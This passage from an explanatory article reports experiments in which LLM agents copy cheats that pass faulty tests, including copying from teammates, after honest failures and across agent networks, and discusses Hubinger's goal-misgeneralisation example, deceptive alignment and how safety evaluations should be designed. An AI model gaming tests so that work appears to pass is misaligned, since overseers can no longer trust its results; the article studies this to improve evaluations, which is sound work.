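The label on a cheat affected how often the agents copied it, which should not have happened if they were only imitating. In one experiment 96 per cent copied an accepted cheat, but only 68 per cent did so when an added line reported that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. Most agents also copied rejected cheats, which should have put them off if they were only learning from outcomes. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34 per cent of the agents who then saw one still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents take an accepted cheat as permission, and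 that any cheat, accepted or not, shows them a method that passes the test.

Other comparisons count against a simple reinforcement account. Agents copied an accepted cheat in all 84 cases when the record attributed it to a teammate, but in 72 of 84 when it attributed the same cheat to their own earlier attempt. We would not expect a learner that reinforces its own rewarded actions to respond less to its own success than to a teammate's. Cheating also rose when agents read a sentence explaining that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, though they had no example or past reward to learn from. Of 68 lone agents who read it, 30 cheated.

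However, agents who saw six honest teammates fail cheated 14 per cent of the time, while agents who saw an empty record never cheated. Those who cheated had seen no cheating to imitate, so they were responding to the failure of honest work. They may have been learning from other agents' rewards, or they may simply have realised that the test was impossible to pass honestly.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents where no submission was labelled as accepted. There, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Together, the experiments show that agents use both examples and information about what the system approves, but not that they run a separate algorithm that updates values from reward.

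### Testing an agent before deployment

On the podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained why good behaviour in training can hide the wrong goal. Suppose an agent trains in small mazes with a green arrow at every exit. It behaves the same way whether it has learned to seek the exit or the arrow. The two goals lead to different behaviour only in a maze where the arrow is somewhere else. There, an agent that seeks the arrow and is good at solving mazes will use that skill to reach the arrow instead of the exit.

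A tester who thinks of this can move the arrow. An inner learner is harder to test because its behaviour also depends on what has happened since the test began. On its first delivery, the robot chooses between the chutes with even odds, whether the screen is working, dark or giving points for red. A thousand tests of one delivery each would reveal nothing about its inner reward signal. Long tests with a working screen would not help either, because the robot would do everything right. The tester has to run long episodes and break the connection between the signal and the task.

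The same problem appears in the language-model experiments. Ten thousand single attempts did not show what GPT-4o-mini would do after seeing its scores, and testing Luna alone would have missed most of the cheating it did in teams. These test contexts lacked the experience that changed the models' behaviour. Neither model had to recognise a test and hide its intentions, a more alarming possibility that Hubinger calls deceptive alignment.

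Clearing the context can undo some of this. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39 per cent. A bad goal in the weights would survive a reset. Agents that keep detailed notes or share a memory may lose this protection. Hubinger also notes that correcting an agent after a mistake helps only if the mistake can be undone.

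Vaid recommends that safety evaluations let agents see their teammates' graded work. In this kind of evaluation, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The models and settings differ, so a good result in one setting may not hold in another.
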